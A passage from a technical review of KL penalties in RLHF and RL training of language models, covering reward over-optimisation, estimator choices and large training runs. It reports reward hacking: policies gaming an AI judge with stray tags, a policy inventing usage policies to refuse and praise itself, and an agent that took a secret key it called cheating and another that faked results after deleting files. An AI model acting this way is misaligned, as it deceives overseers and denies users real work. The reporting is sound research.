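The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero. With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = e², or about 7.4, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 55 nats and a gold score of 1.48. By 403 nats the gold score is back to zero, the level of the starting policy. With a slightly worse proxy, for which the fitted β is 0.22, the best stopping point comes much earlier, at 32 nats, and the peak gold score falls to 1.24.

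Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Their formula for reinforcement learning was tested less rigorously, because they had already seen the later data when they chose it. That formula probably fails for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, while the fitted β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. With a larger proxy, policies could therefore move further from the starting model before their gold scores began to fall. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less from training,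 but both scores peaked at nearly the same KL.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not make the gold score fall, which matches Kwa and colleagues' proof for light-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike those the proxy was trained on.

New labels from the current policy should then help, and the fitted formula gives a rough estimate of how much. Suppose a team covers a total distance d in k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score is βd log k higher than with a single round. With the illustrative values above, three rounds raise it from 1.48 to 3.10. A later simulation with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), found less over-optimisation with each round, but the improvements began to level off after the third.

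### What the penalty changed

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised one, but not measurably higher gold scores. All the runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL, but the penalised runs settled at some point on it while the unpenalised run continued. The team therefore compared the penalty's effect on the gold score to that of stopping early.

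The formula for the optimal policy suggests why the proxy score was higher. That policy has the highest average proxy reward of any policy at the same KL divergence from the starting model. A penalty steers training towards it and discourages changes that increase the divergence without raising the reward. In these runs, almost all of the additional proxy reward appears to have come from errors in the proxy.

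This result makes it more plausible that InstructGPT's run without a penalty got poor human ratings because it continued too long. A developer would need to know where quality peaks either to stop such a run at the right point or to choose the right penalty coefficient. The penalty's practical advantage is that further training changes the policy little once it has settled near its optimum.

Gao and colleagues warned that the finding might be particularly sensitive to their training settings, which were mostly PPO's defaults. Their runs without a KL penalty still used PPO's clipping, which indirectly slows the drift from the starting model. Clipping seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why. Contrary to their result, Lambert states that a larger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, although training may take more steps to reach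 that KL.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though DPO trains on comparisons directly and so has no separate proxy for the policy to exploit. They also found it with IPO and SLiC, which apply other loss functions to the same log ratios. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of the penalty coefficient. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset.

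Win rates rose and then fell as weaker penalties let the KL divergence grow. Many runs with weak penalties peaked after a quarter of one pass over the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, like the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well, so the data support the general shape of the curve more than the logarithmic term.

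GPT-4 did not label the training data, so it was not a gold model in the strict sense. Part of the decline could come from differences between GPT-4's preferences and those of the human labelers.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the data. Suppose one labeler prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and the starting model gives both the same probability. DPO's loss is then at its minimum whenever the policy gives A and B equal probability, even if both are close to zero and the rest goes to an answer C that nobody compared. In a small simulation with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved considerable probability to sequences missing from the data. DPO's loss uses the starting model's probabilities only for recorded answers, so unlike a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples, it does not directly penalise this kind of drift.

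### Resetting the starting model

In a reference reset, the program replaces the frozen model in the KL penalty with a copy of the current policy, then continues training. Developers introduced resets in long training runs on reasoning tasks to keep the penalty from outweighing the reward.

If every round of training reached its optimum, resets would only weaken the penalty. The first round would produce π₁ ∝ π₀ · e^(r/β). The second would start from π₁ and multiply by the same factor again, so after k rounds

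π_k ∝ π₀ · e^(kr/β) = π₀ · e^(r/(β/k))

This is also the optimum of a single round with coefficient β/k and the original starting model. In the earlier example with three answers, two rounds at β = 1 give the worst answer a probability of 0.16 and the best answer 0.72, as does one round at β = 0.5.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Johannes Ackermann and colleagues, tests this prediction on trained models. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the policies were trained against smaller proxy models with a variant of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of posts for which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary.

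| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | GRPO with a fixed starting model | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets added 8 to 16 points for three of the models and none for the fourth. A more direct test of the formula compared a run at a fixed β of 0.06 with one at β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps. The two should have roughly the same optimum after five or six rounds. Their proxy rewards were similar at step 1,200, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

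The equation describes only the optimum for the proxy reward. Two policies still in training can earn the same average proxy reward with different texts, and the proxy may overrate one policy's texts more than the other's. Ackermann and colleagues looked for the cause in how training changed during each round. At the start of a round, the reward rose quickly and the gradient was large. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the proxy better predicted the gold model's choices between the policy's own summaries. The next round started from this policy, and the penalty kept training close to it.

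Two comparisons on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model support the view that resets do more than weaken the penalty. None of the fixed values of β tested matched the gold scores achieved with resets. Keeping the original starting model and dividing β by the round number did better than a fixed β but still scored lower than resets. This result differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that the gold score depends only on the KL divergence, but their runs never changed the frozen model. The proposed mechanism is less certain than the gain, because the evidence for it is only that the gradient and the proxy's errors shrank together. Resets also require many more training steps.

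### Penalising the gradient instead

Ackermann and colleagues then replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the gradient itself. The policy maximises

E[r] − γ · ‖∇E[r]‖²

where γ sets the strength of the new penalty. The program estimates its effect by computing the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it, and computing the gradient again. The penalty favours flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward.

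The argument for flat maxima assumes that nearly identical answers have nearly the same true quality. If the proxy gives two such answers very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. Near a flat maximum, the policy should produce fewer such pairs. The proof applies to a policy that chooses continuous actions from a normal distribution, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. It also doesn't cover a proxy that overrates a wide range of similar texts by the same amount. The gradient penalty could even favour such texts.

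In a test on general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had a win rate against reference answers of 26.3% before reinforcement learning. Training raised it to 44.2% with no added penalty, 49.2% with the KL penalty and resets, 52.8% with the KL penalty alone, and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. The team stopped all these runs early based on the win rate during training, so in this test the KL penalty raised the win rate beyond what early stopping alone achieved.

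The differences between methods were less stable at 1.5 billion parameters, where the team repeated the whole procedure three times, including the supervised training and the reward model. The KL penalty's win rate varied between 25.1% and 38.5%. The gradient penalty's win rate was 1.6 to 3.2 points higher than the KL penalty's each time, but resets had the best result in one of the three repetitions.

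### When a program can check the answer

Math problems with known answers provide a true reward that does not depend on a model's judgement. Ackermann and colleagues trained on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, with two versions of the reward. One was an exact check of the final answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. Both versions also gave points for correct formatting. The table shows percent accuracy on new problems.

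| Training | Exact check, 0.5B policy | Exact check, 1.5B policy | Model as judge, 0.5B policy | Model as judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No added penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the exact check, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the model as judge, it prevented the larger policy's score from collapsing from 37.5% to 1.9%. Unrestrained policies learned to exploit the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The team did not tune the KL coefficient for these math runs, so a better value might have narrowed the gap to the gradient penalty.

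*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also found that the benefit of the KL penalty depended on the quality of the reward. With an ordinary reward model, PPO did much better with the penalty than without it. After further training made the reward model less likely to overrate unfamiliar answers, the penalty was no longer necessary.

A check that accepts some wrong answers is a harder case, because it gives them the same reward as correct ones. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that for any single prompt, no value of β changes the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones at the optimum, because answers with equal rewards keep their relative proportions from the starting model.

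The share of accepted answers that are wrong can still change when measured over a set of prompts. Suppose the check accepts 90% of the starting model's answers to an easy prompt, and 1% of those accepted answers are wrong. On a hard prompt it accepts 10%, and half of those are wrong. Over both prompts, about 6% of accepted answers are wrong at the start. With a very weak penalty, the check accepts almost all of the policy's answers to both prompts, so each prompt contributes about half of the accepted answers and the share rises to about 26%. A stronger penalty keeps the share lower in this example, but only because the policy improves less on the hard prompt.

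Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove more broadly, in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, that a restraint computed only from the policy and the check cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking a loss of correct answers. If the correct and incorrect answers among those accepted were swapped, the restraint would have the same inputs and make the same update. Moya et al. therefore add audits of some accepted answers, which reveal whether those answers are correct.

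### What a synthetic judge cannot show about people

Gold models are more consistent than human labelers. Gao and colleagues' gold model always labeled the higher-scoring answer as better, whereas even Stiennon and colleagues often disagreed among themselves about summaries. The gold and proxy models were also both versions of GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues caution that similarities between reward models might prevent their results from applying to people. A proxy may predict another network's scores more accurately than it predicts human judgements, in which case the safe range of KL divergence would be smaller with human labels.

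The gold score is also the true reward by definition, so these experiments cannot detect errors in the gold model. They therefore leave out cases where labels differ from human intent, such as the labelers' preference in 2019 for copied summaries. Gao and colleagues call this gap the main limitation of their study.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a policy that exploited the gold judge as well as the proxy. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, the policies showed the usual over-optimisation. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score stayed high. The researchers read the outputs and found that the policy refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly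 violated, and added an assessment praising the refusal. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a reasoning judge won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

Liu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their main runs because they had not seen it improve performance. But their performance measure gave high scores to useless refusals, so one cannot tell from their result whether people would have preferred answers from a policy trained with the penalty.

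## Studies of how the penalty is estimated and coded

The KL penalty is a single term in the derivations, but training code implements it in several ways, some of which do not pull the policy toward the starting model.

### Three estimates of one divergence

With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10²³⁵ possible texts of 50 tokens, so training programs estimate the KL divergence by averaging some function of the two models' probabilities over the policy's samples. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, trace the three usual functions to a 2020 blog post by John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper. With q = π₀/π, they are

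k1 = −log q

k2 = (log q)²/2

k3 = q − 1 − log q

The table gives their values for a text that the policy is half as likely to write as the starting model is (q = 2) and for one that it is 20 times as likely to write (q = 1/20).

| Estimator | q = 2 | q = 1/20 | Unbiased | Can be negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.69 | 3.00 | yes | yes |
| k2 | 0.24 | 4.49 | no | no |
| k3 | 0.31 | 2.05 | yes | no |

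An estimator is unbiased if its average over the policy's texts equals the true divergence. k1 is unbiased by definition. k3 adds q − 1 to k1, where q = π₀/π. The average of q is Σ π · (π₀/π) = Σ π₀ = 1, so the added term averages to zero and k3 is also unbiased, provided the policy gives some probability to every text that the starting model can write. k2 is close to the true divergence only while the two models are similar.

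Schulman's post called k3 strictly better than k1 because it is also unbiased but usually varies less between samples. Liu and colleagues show that this advantage can disappear when the models differ a lot. They estimated the divergence of a narrow normal distribution from a wide one, which is 1.134 nats, four times with 10,000 samples each. The k1 averages were between 1.126 and 1.135, while the k3 averages were between 0.66 and 0.98. The k3 averages were too low because much of the average of q comes from samples so rare that 10,000 draws miss most of them.

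### Why a good estimate can have a wrong gradient

PPO implementations usually include the penalty in the reward and treat the estimate as a fixed number, so the penalty affects the policy only by lowering the reward for the sampled text. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss, and the program differentiates the estimate with respect to the policy's parameters.

Neither placement gives the full gradient in general. A change in the parameters affects the average of an estimator k both by changing its value for each text and by changing how often the policy writes each text:

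∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇ log π]

Putting the penalty k in the loss gives only the gradient term E[∇k], because automatic differentiation does not differentiate through the sampling. If the penalty is in the reward instead, the only term is E[k · ∇ log π].

Suppose the policy chooses token A with probability 0.8 and token B with probability 0.2, while the starting model gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.193 nats. If a single parameter sets the log odds of A, the slope of the divergence with respect to that parameter is 0.222. Training that lowers the penalty should therefore reduce the parameter and bring the probabilities back toward 0.5. The table shows the average slope given by each way of estimating and coding the penalty.

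| Estimator | Average value | Slope in the reward | Slope in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.172 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| k3 | 0.193 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

Putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, which agrees with Korbak and colleagues' proof that REINFORCE needs no extra term. If k1 is in the loss instead, its expected gradient is zero, because the starting model's log probability does not depend on the policy's parameters and the remaining term, E[∇ log π], is always zero. The program still computes the divergence correctly, but the loss term only adds noise to the gradient and does not penalize the divergence.

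k2 has the wrong average value, yet in the loss it has the right gradient, because the derivative of (log q)²/2 is −log q · ∇ log π, the same expression that k1 gives in the reward. Liu and colleagues prove this equivalence for on-policy training, treating the whole answer as a single action. It does not carry over exactly to a program that applies k2 token by token. Such a program charges each token only for its own log ratio, whereas k1 in the reward also charges it for drift in the tokens that follow.

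GRPO puts k3 in the loss, so the penalty's gradient multiplies ∇ log π by 1 − q instead of −log q. The two factors are nearly equal when q is close to 1. At q = 1/20, k3 gives 0.95 instead of 3.00, and its factor can never exceed 1, so the penalty only weakly corrects text that the policy has made far more probable. At q = 1,000, it gives −999 instead of −6.9, so one rarely sampled token can cause a huge update. Although k3 estimates the reverse KL divergence, *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that its average gradient in the loss is that of the forward KL divergence at each token, given the text that the policy has written so far.

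With k3 in the reward, the slope in the example is negative, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the starting model. The average gradient here equals the reverse KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient. The two gradients almost cancel when the policy has drifted only a little from the starting model. After a larger drift, the difference can have either sign.

### Training runs with each version

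*A Comedy of Estimators* trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems with 7,500 training examples. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. The study tested the KL estimators k1 and k3, placing each either in the reward or in the loss, with the penalty coefficient β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. It made one update for each batch of new answers.

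With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely in every run. With k1 in the loss, the penalty's average effect is zero, so training should have matched training without a penalty. Instead, it became unstable for Qwen at two of the four values of β and for Llama at every value except 0.1. When the team made four updates per batch, the Qwen runs with k1 in the loss collapsed at every β. The team suggests that the term's noise causes the damage.

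The other two versions, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, trained stably. After 250 steps at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward gave more accurate models than k3 in the loss. For Qwen, accuracy was on average 6% higher on two sets of math problems and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% on math and 4% on the science questions. These are relative gains, so a 6% gain on an accuracy of 50% would be three points.

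This comparison holds β constant, but the same β does not restrain the policy equally in both versions. Accuracy fell as β rose, so a better-chosen β for k3 might remove some of k1's advantage. The team also measured entropy and the forward KL divergence during training and concluded that neither directly explained the difference in accuracy.

A further test also supports the gradient explanation. Placing the same estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient, so k3's gradient is correct on-policy. In the two-token example, the parts are −0.078 and 0.300, which add up to the true slope of 0.222. The team trained Qwen this way for 150 steps at β = 0.1. All three versions with correct gradients (k1 in the reward, k1 in both places and k3 in both places) outperformed k3 in the loss alone. k1 in the reward did best on math, and k3 in both places did best on the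 science questions.

Liu and colleagues' experiments are less favourable to the penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 7,300 math problems, using GRPO with on-policy updates and β = 0.5. The table shows average accuracy (%) on math tests and on general tests of science and other subjects.

| Training | Math, 1.5B | General, 1.5B | Math, 7B | General, 7B |
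|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.0 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No penalty | 31.3 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 in the loss | 30.9 | 25.3 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in the loss | 24.0 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 in the loss | 24.1 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

As the theory predicts, k1 in the loss gave results close to those without a penalty, although the 7-billion-parameter policy drifted sharply late in training. k2 kept the policy closer to the starting model than k3 did and made the rewards less variable. Liu and colleagues recommend k2 for this reason, but it scored slightly below k3 in three of the four columns and almost the same in the fourth. Both scored far below the runs without a penalty.

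The coefficient is a likely reason for the low scores. At 0.5, it is 500 times the 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, and the experiment tried no other value. The general tests also partly measure whether a model answers in the expected form. Before training, the smaller model scored 3.5% on one multiple-choice science test, far below chance. A model kept close to it will also fail to answer in the expected form, so these results are weak evidence on whether a weaker penalty protects knowledge outside the training domain.

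### When an earlier policy wrote the texts

The gradients above are valid when the current policy generated every text. When a program makes several updates with one batch, the texts come from an older policy, π_old. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio w = π/π_old, called the importance weight.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO applies this weight to the reward but not to k3. In the two-token example, if the program sampled its texts while the policy still gave both tokens a probability of 0.5, the unweighted average of k3 is 0.339 instead of 0.193, and the slope is 0.64 instead of 0.222. Training on one batch normally changes the policy much less than this, but the error can go in either direction, so a different β cannot correct it in general.

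Their correction replaces k3 with w · k3 in the loss. Since w also depends on the policy, differentiating the product gives

∇(w · k3) = w · (k3 + 1 − q) · ∇ log π = −w · log q · ∇ log π

The factor is now −log q, as the reverse KL divergence requires. The correction therefore matters even for the first update, when w equals 1 but still has a gradient. The correction makes the gradient right for each token's distribution, but a correct gradient for the divergence over whole texts sampled from an older policy would also have to account for changes in the probability of the preceding tokens.

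Zhang and colleagues report that their full method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO, a training recipe without a KL penalty, on the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, a US mathematics competition. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it reached 52% on the 2025 problems, versus 47% for the official Qwen3-4B-Instruct model. The method combines the corrected penalty with clipped importance weights and a periodically updated reference model, so the effect of restoring the missing weight cannot be separated out from these results.

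Large training runs often update the policy on texts generated by an earlier version of it, because some machines generate texts while others do the updates. *A Comedy of Estimators* tested this with a lag of about ten steps, on MATH and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. It compared k1 and k3, each placed in either the reward or the loss, at β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, even though neither gradient is exact for old texts. In those two cases the penalty helped keep training stable despite the lag, a benefit unrelated to errors in the reward.

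### Joining the penalty with PPO's update limit

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that PPO's clipping and the KL penalty increasingly conflict as training moves the policy away from its start, because each new policy must remain close to both the current policy and the starting model. They replace the usual penalty with a weighted sum of two divergences:

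β · [α · KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π‖π_t)]

Here π_t is the policy at the start of the update, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the starting model. They prove that this equals a single penalty toward a blended model proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α). At α = 0.5, a text with probability 0.01 under the starting model and 0.25 under the current policy has probability 0.05 in the blend, before rescaling.

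In a test of helpfulness, Qwen2-72B-Instruct compared answers to 1,000 prompts. It rated standard PPO's answers above the starting model's 81% of the time. With the two-part penalty, this rose to 88% without PPO's clipping and 90% with it. Against standard PPO, these two versions won 59% and 60% of the time.

The blend mainly changes the route that training takes. If every update reached its optimum, repeated updates would approach

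π ∝ π₀ · e^(r/(αβ))

This is also the optimum for an ordinary KL penalty with coefficient αβ. But Ackermann et al. showed with their resets that two training procedures with the same optimum can produce models of different quality. He et al. also found higher rewards than standard PPO at the same KL divergence, but those rewards were the reward model's scores.

### The same coefficient, different objectives

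Two papers can both report "a KL penalty with β = 0.01" and have trained on different objectives. The earlier example with three answers, in which the starting model strongly prefers the worst answer, A, and seldom gives the best, C, shows how much this can matter. If each answer is a single token and on-policy training runs until the average update is zero, β = 1 leads to these policies:

| Penalty | A | B | C |
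|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The formula for the optimal policy, and the arguments about Bayesian inference and diversity that rest on it, describe only the first row.

Another difference arises because GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation but does not scale a penalty in the loss. This division makes the reward count 2.3 times as much relative to the penalty if one answer in four is correct, and about eight times as much if one in 64 is correct. When the penalty is part of the reward, the division scales both together. The same β therefore restrains the policy by different amounts in the two placements, and with the penalty in the loss, the restraint also varies from prompt to prompt.

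Two runs of the same algorithm can use different penalties. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) first writes GRPO's objective with the plain log ratio inside the importance-weighted term, then gives a clipped version that uses k3. Training libraries such as VeRL and OpenRLHF let users choose the estimator and its placement through separate settings. Published KL curves can also differ because programs log different estimators. At q = 1/20, k1 is 3.00 and k2 is 4.49.

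To compare results between papers, readers need to know β, the estimator, where the penalty is applied, any importance weights and how the reward is scaled. Without these details, a GRPO run that improves when its developers remove the penalty is evidence only against the term they removed, at the strength they used. A correctly computed reverse KL penalty might have performed differently.

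## Reports from large training runs that keep, weaken or drop the penalty

Technical reports from AI developers describe much larger training runs than most of the experiments above, but runs of that size are expensive to repeat with one setting changed. A few reports compare runs with and without a KL penalty. Most only give a setting and a reason for it, which is evidence of what the developers believed and what worked well enough to publish, but not a test of the penalty's effect.

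### Reasoning models in 2025

Early in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. For a variant called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning first. It used GRPO, whose standard form includes a KL penalty. In March 2025, two teams trying to match R1-Zero's results published their training methods, and both left out the penalty.

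In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with PPO on about 129,000 math and reasoning problems, using a verifiable reward for the final answer. On the 7-billion-parameter model, they compared runs with a KL term in the reward, in the loss, or in neither. The run with neither had the highest average accuracy on two sets of math problems and one of graduate-level science questions, and its answers grew longer during training. They also found this run the most stable. In a second comparison, a Llama 3.1 model with supervised fine-tuning also did better when trained without a KL term in the loss.

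These measured comparisons cover both placements of the penalty, so a faulty gradient in the loss is less likely to explain the whole result. But Hu and colleagues report only which terms were present, not how strong they were, so a weaker penalty might have done no harm.

Their 32-billion-parameter model, also trained without a penalty, solved 48.1% of the AIME 2024 problems. DeepSeek's model, trained from the same starting model, had solved 47.0% after ten times as many training steps. This second result is weak evidence about the penalty's effect, because the two runs also differed in algorithm, data and reward.

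*DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a reason for dropping the penalty but does not measure the effect. The team reached 50% on AIME 2024 with half of DeepSeek's training steps, again starting from Qwen2.5-32B. They started with plain GRPO, which scored 30%, and reported the score as they added each of five changes, but removing the penalty is not one of the five. They argue that RLHF aims to align a model without moving it far from its initial state, whereas a model learning long reasoning can move far away, so the restriction is unnecessary.

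The DAPO team also loosened PPO's clipping because the policy's entropy collapsed early in training. With the usual ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it stops contributing to the update. The team raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the sampling probability, which kept the answers more varied. Ziegler and colleagues had valued the KL penalty partly as an entropy bonus, and DAPO used the higher clipping limit to maintain entropy instead.

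Earlier teams had adopted the KL penalty from Stiennon and colleagues, and later teams followed DAPO in dropping it. *UloRL* (2025), a training recipe for very long outputs, lists the removal of the KL term among the features it adopts from DAPO.

### The reasons for leaving it out

Both teams argue that their rewards are hard to exploit. The DAPO team used final-answer accuracy because training tends to exploit the errors of reward models. They had a language model rewrite the problems so that every answer was an integer, which a program can compare without parsing mistakes. Hu and colleagues reported that complicated reward functions were unnecessary and could encourage exploitation. If the check is correct, the policy does not need to stay near texts that a reward model has seen. This agrees with Ackermann and colleagues' tests on math problems, where the KL penalty prevented a collapse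 when a model graded the answers but did not help when an exact check was used.

The distance argument depends on how a training run applies the penalty. A penalty included in the reward grows with the length of the answer. At 0.1 nats per token and β = 0.02, a 10,000-token chain of reasoning loses 20 points, while a correct answer gains only one, so a short wrong answer would score higher than a long correct one. Standard GRPO averages the penalty over the tokens of each answer, so the same drift per token gives the same penalty at any length. The argument is much weaker against this form, which DeepSeek-R1 used.

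A policy trained without the penalty does not necessarily keep drifting from the starting model. Lambert plots a run that applied GRPO with β = 0 directly to OLMo-2-7B, an open pretrained model. Over about a million episodes, the verifiable reward rose, while the KL divergence increased at first and then fluctuated. Training on the policy's own samples tends to favour solutions near the starting model even without a penalty.

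The most practical reason to drop the penalty is to save memory and computation. A frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter starting model occupies 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and it has to process every token that the policy writes. Training the policy itself takes several times as much memory. Hu and colleagues add that without the penalty there is no coefficient to tune and less code to maintain. These savings justify dropping the penalty if it contributes nothing, which has to be shown separately.

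Hu and colleagues found no loss of other skills in their 32-billion-parameter model, which was trained without the penalty, whereas the first version of InstructGPT lost some skills even with one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, the model scored 84.9%, compared with 83.3% for the pretrained model. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 55.1% to 74.4%. Both tests reward careful reasoning toward one correct option, which is close to what the model was trained to do. They do not measure writing, conversation or translation, and there was no penalised model of the same size for comparison.

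### Resetting the starting model in long runs

Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), a 2025 method for long runs with verifiable rewards, keeps the penalty but periodically resets the starting model. According to an updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training without resets stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence comes to dominate the objective.

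A verifiable reward has an upper limit, but the KL divergence can keep growing. A policy that already solves 80% of its problems can gain at most 0.2 points of average reward, so a modest additional penalty can outweigh any further improvement. Resetting the reference model to the current policy returns the measured divergence to zero, so the next small improvements incur almost no penalty.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), also about prolonged training, describes why its team used resets. When they simply extended their first run, scores on a validation set of programming contest problems dropped sharply. In other cases, progress levelled off while the KL divergence jumped. The team then reset both the frozen model and the optimizer's state, the running averages of past gradients that determine the size of each update. They report that this restored stability and let the model keep improving.

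The team reset the reference model and the optimizer state together, so the new optimizer state may explain some of the improvement. They also did this after training had gone wrong, when it might have partly recovered anyway. Divergence jumped while the penalty was in place, so the penalty was not keeping the policy steady at the strength they used. Resetting removed the penalty for earlier drift without making the penalty stronger. The earlier experiments with a gold model are better evidence for resets because they included runs with a fixed starting model, although those runs used learned rewards.

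Long runs can collapse even without a penalty, so an accumulated penalty cannot be the only reason they fail. Not every long run needs resets, either. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained their largest model for 1,100 steps without a penalty, then for 100 more on the hardest problems.

### Tool-using agents in 2026

Several developers of large open models had dropped the penalty by 2026. According to Lambert, the team behind GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a frozen reference model, though no reason is given for the Kimi models. Hu and colleagues list Moonshot's earlier reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, among those trained with KL regularisation.

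The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tested a small KL penalty in *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which trained open models to work in a computer terminal. The model types a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, for up to 64 rounds. Training raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model's score from 21.0% to 33.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks.

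Lambert, one of the paper's authors, says that a small KL penalty made collapses during training less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses β = 0. The revised paper lists this setting without the comparison, and Lambert gives no figures, so nobody outside the team can judge how large these effects were. It is also unclear whether the lower reward would have meant fewer solved tasks.

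Making a collapse milder helps a team less if it can discard the failing run. Ivison and colleagues evaluated their models every 100 steps and kept the version that did best on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set of terminal tasks. According to Ai2's model card, the released version of *tmax 9b* came from step 200 of 500. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold model, stopping early protected the true reward about as well as a penalty did.

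Verifiable rewards are easier to fool in this kind of work than in problems with an integer answer, because a test of whether a server has been repaired may check only one file. Ivison and colleagues had a language model review their 14,601 generated tasks, and it flagged the checks as too weak in 76.4% of them. In another 10.9%, the starting files revealed the answer. The team repaired most of these tasks and discarded the rest. A model trained on the repaired set solved 65.6% of the Terminal-Bench Lite tasks, compared with 59.8% for one trained on the original set. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the difference was only 2.3 points, about the size of the measurement error.

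Even after training on the repaired tasks, the model sometimes looked for shortcuts. When asked to break a cipher, it imported the secret key from the program's own code, called this cheating in its reasoning, and submitted the solution anyway. In another task, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholders with the same names, and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. Ivison and colleagues do not link this behaviour to the missing penalty, and they have no model trained with the penalty for comparison.

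### Drift from the model that generates the samples

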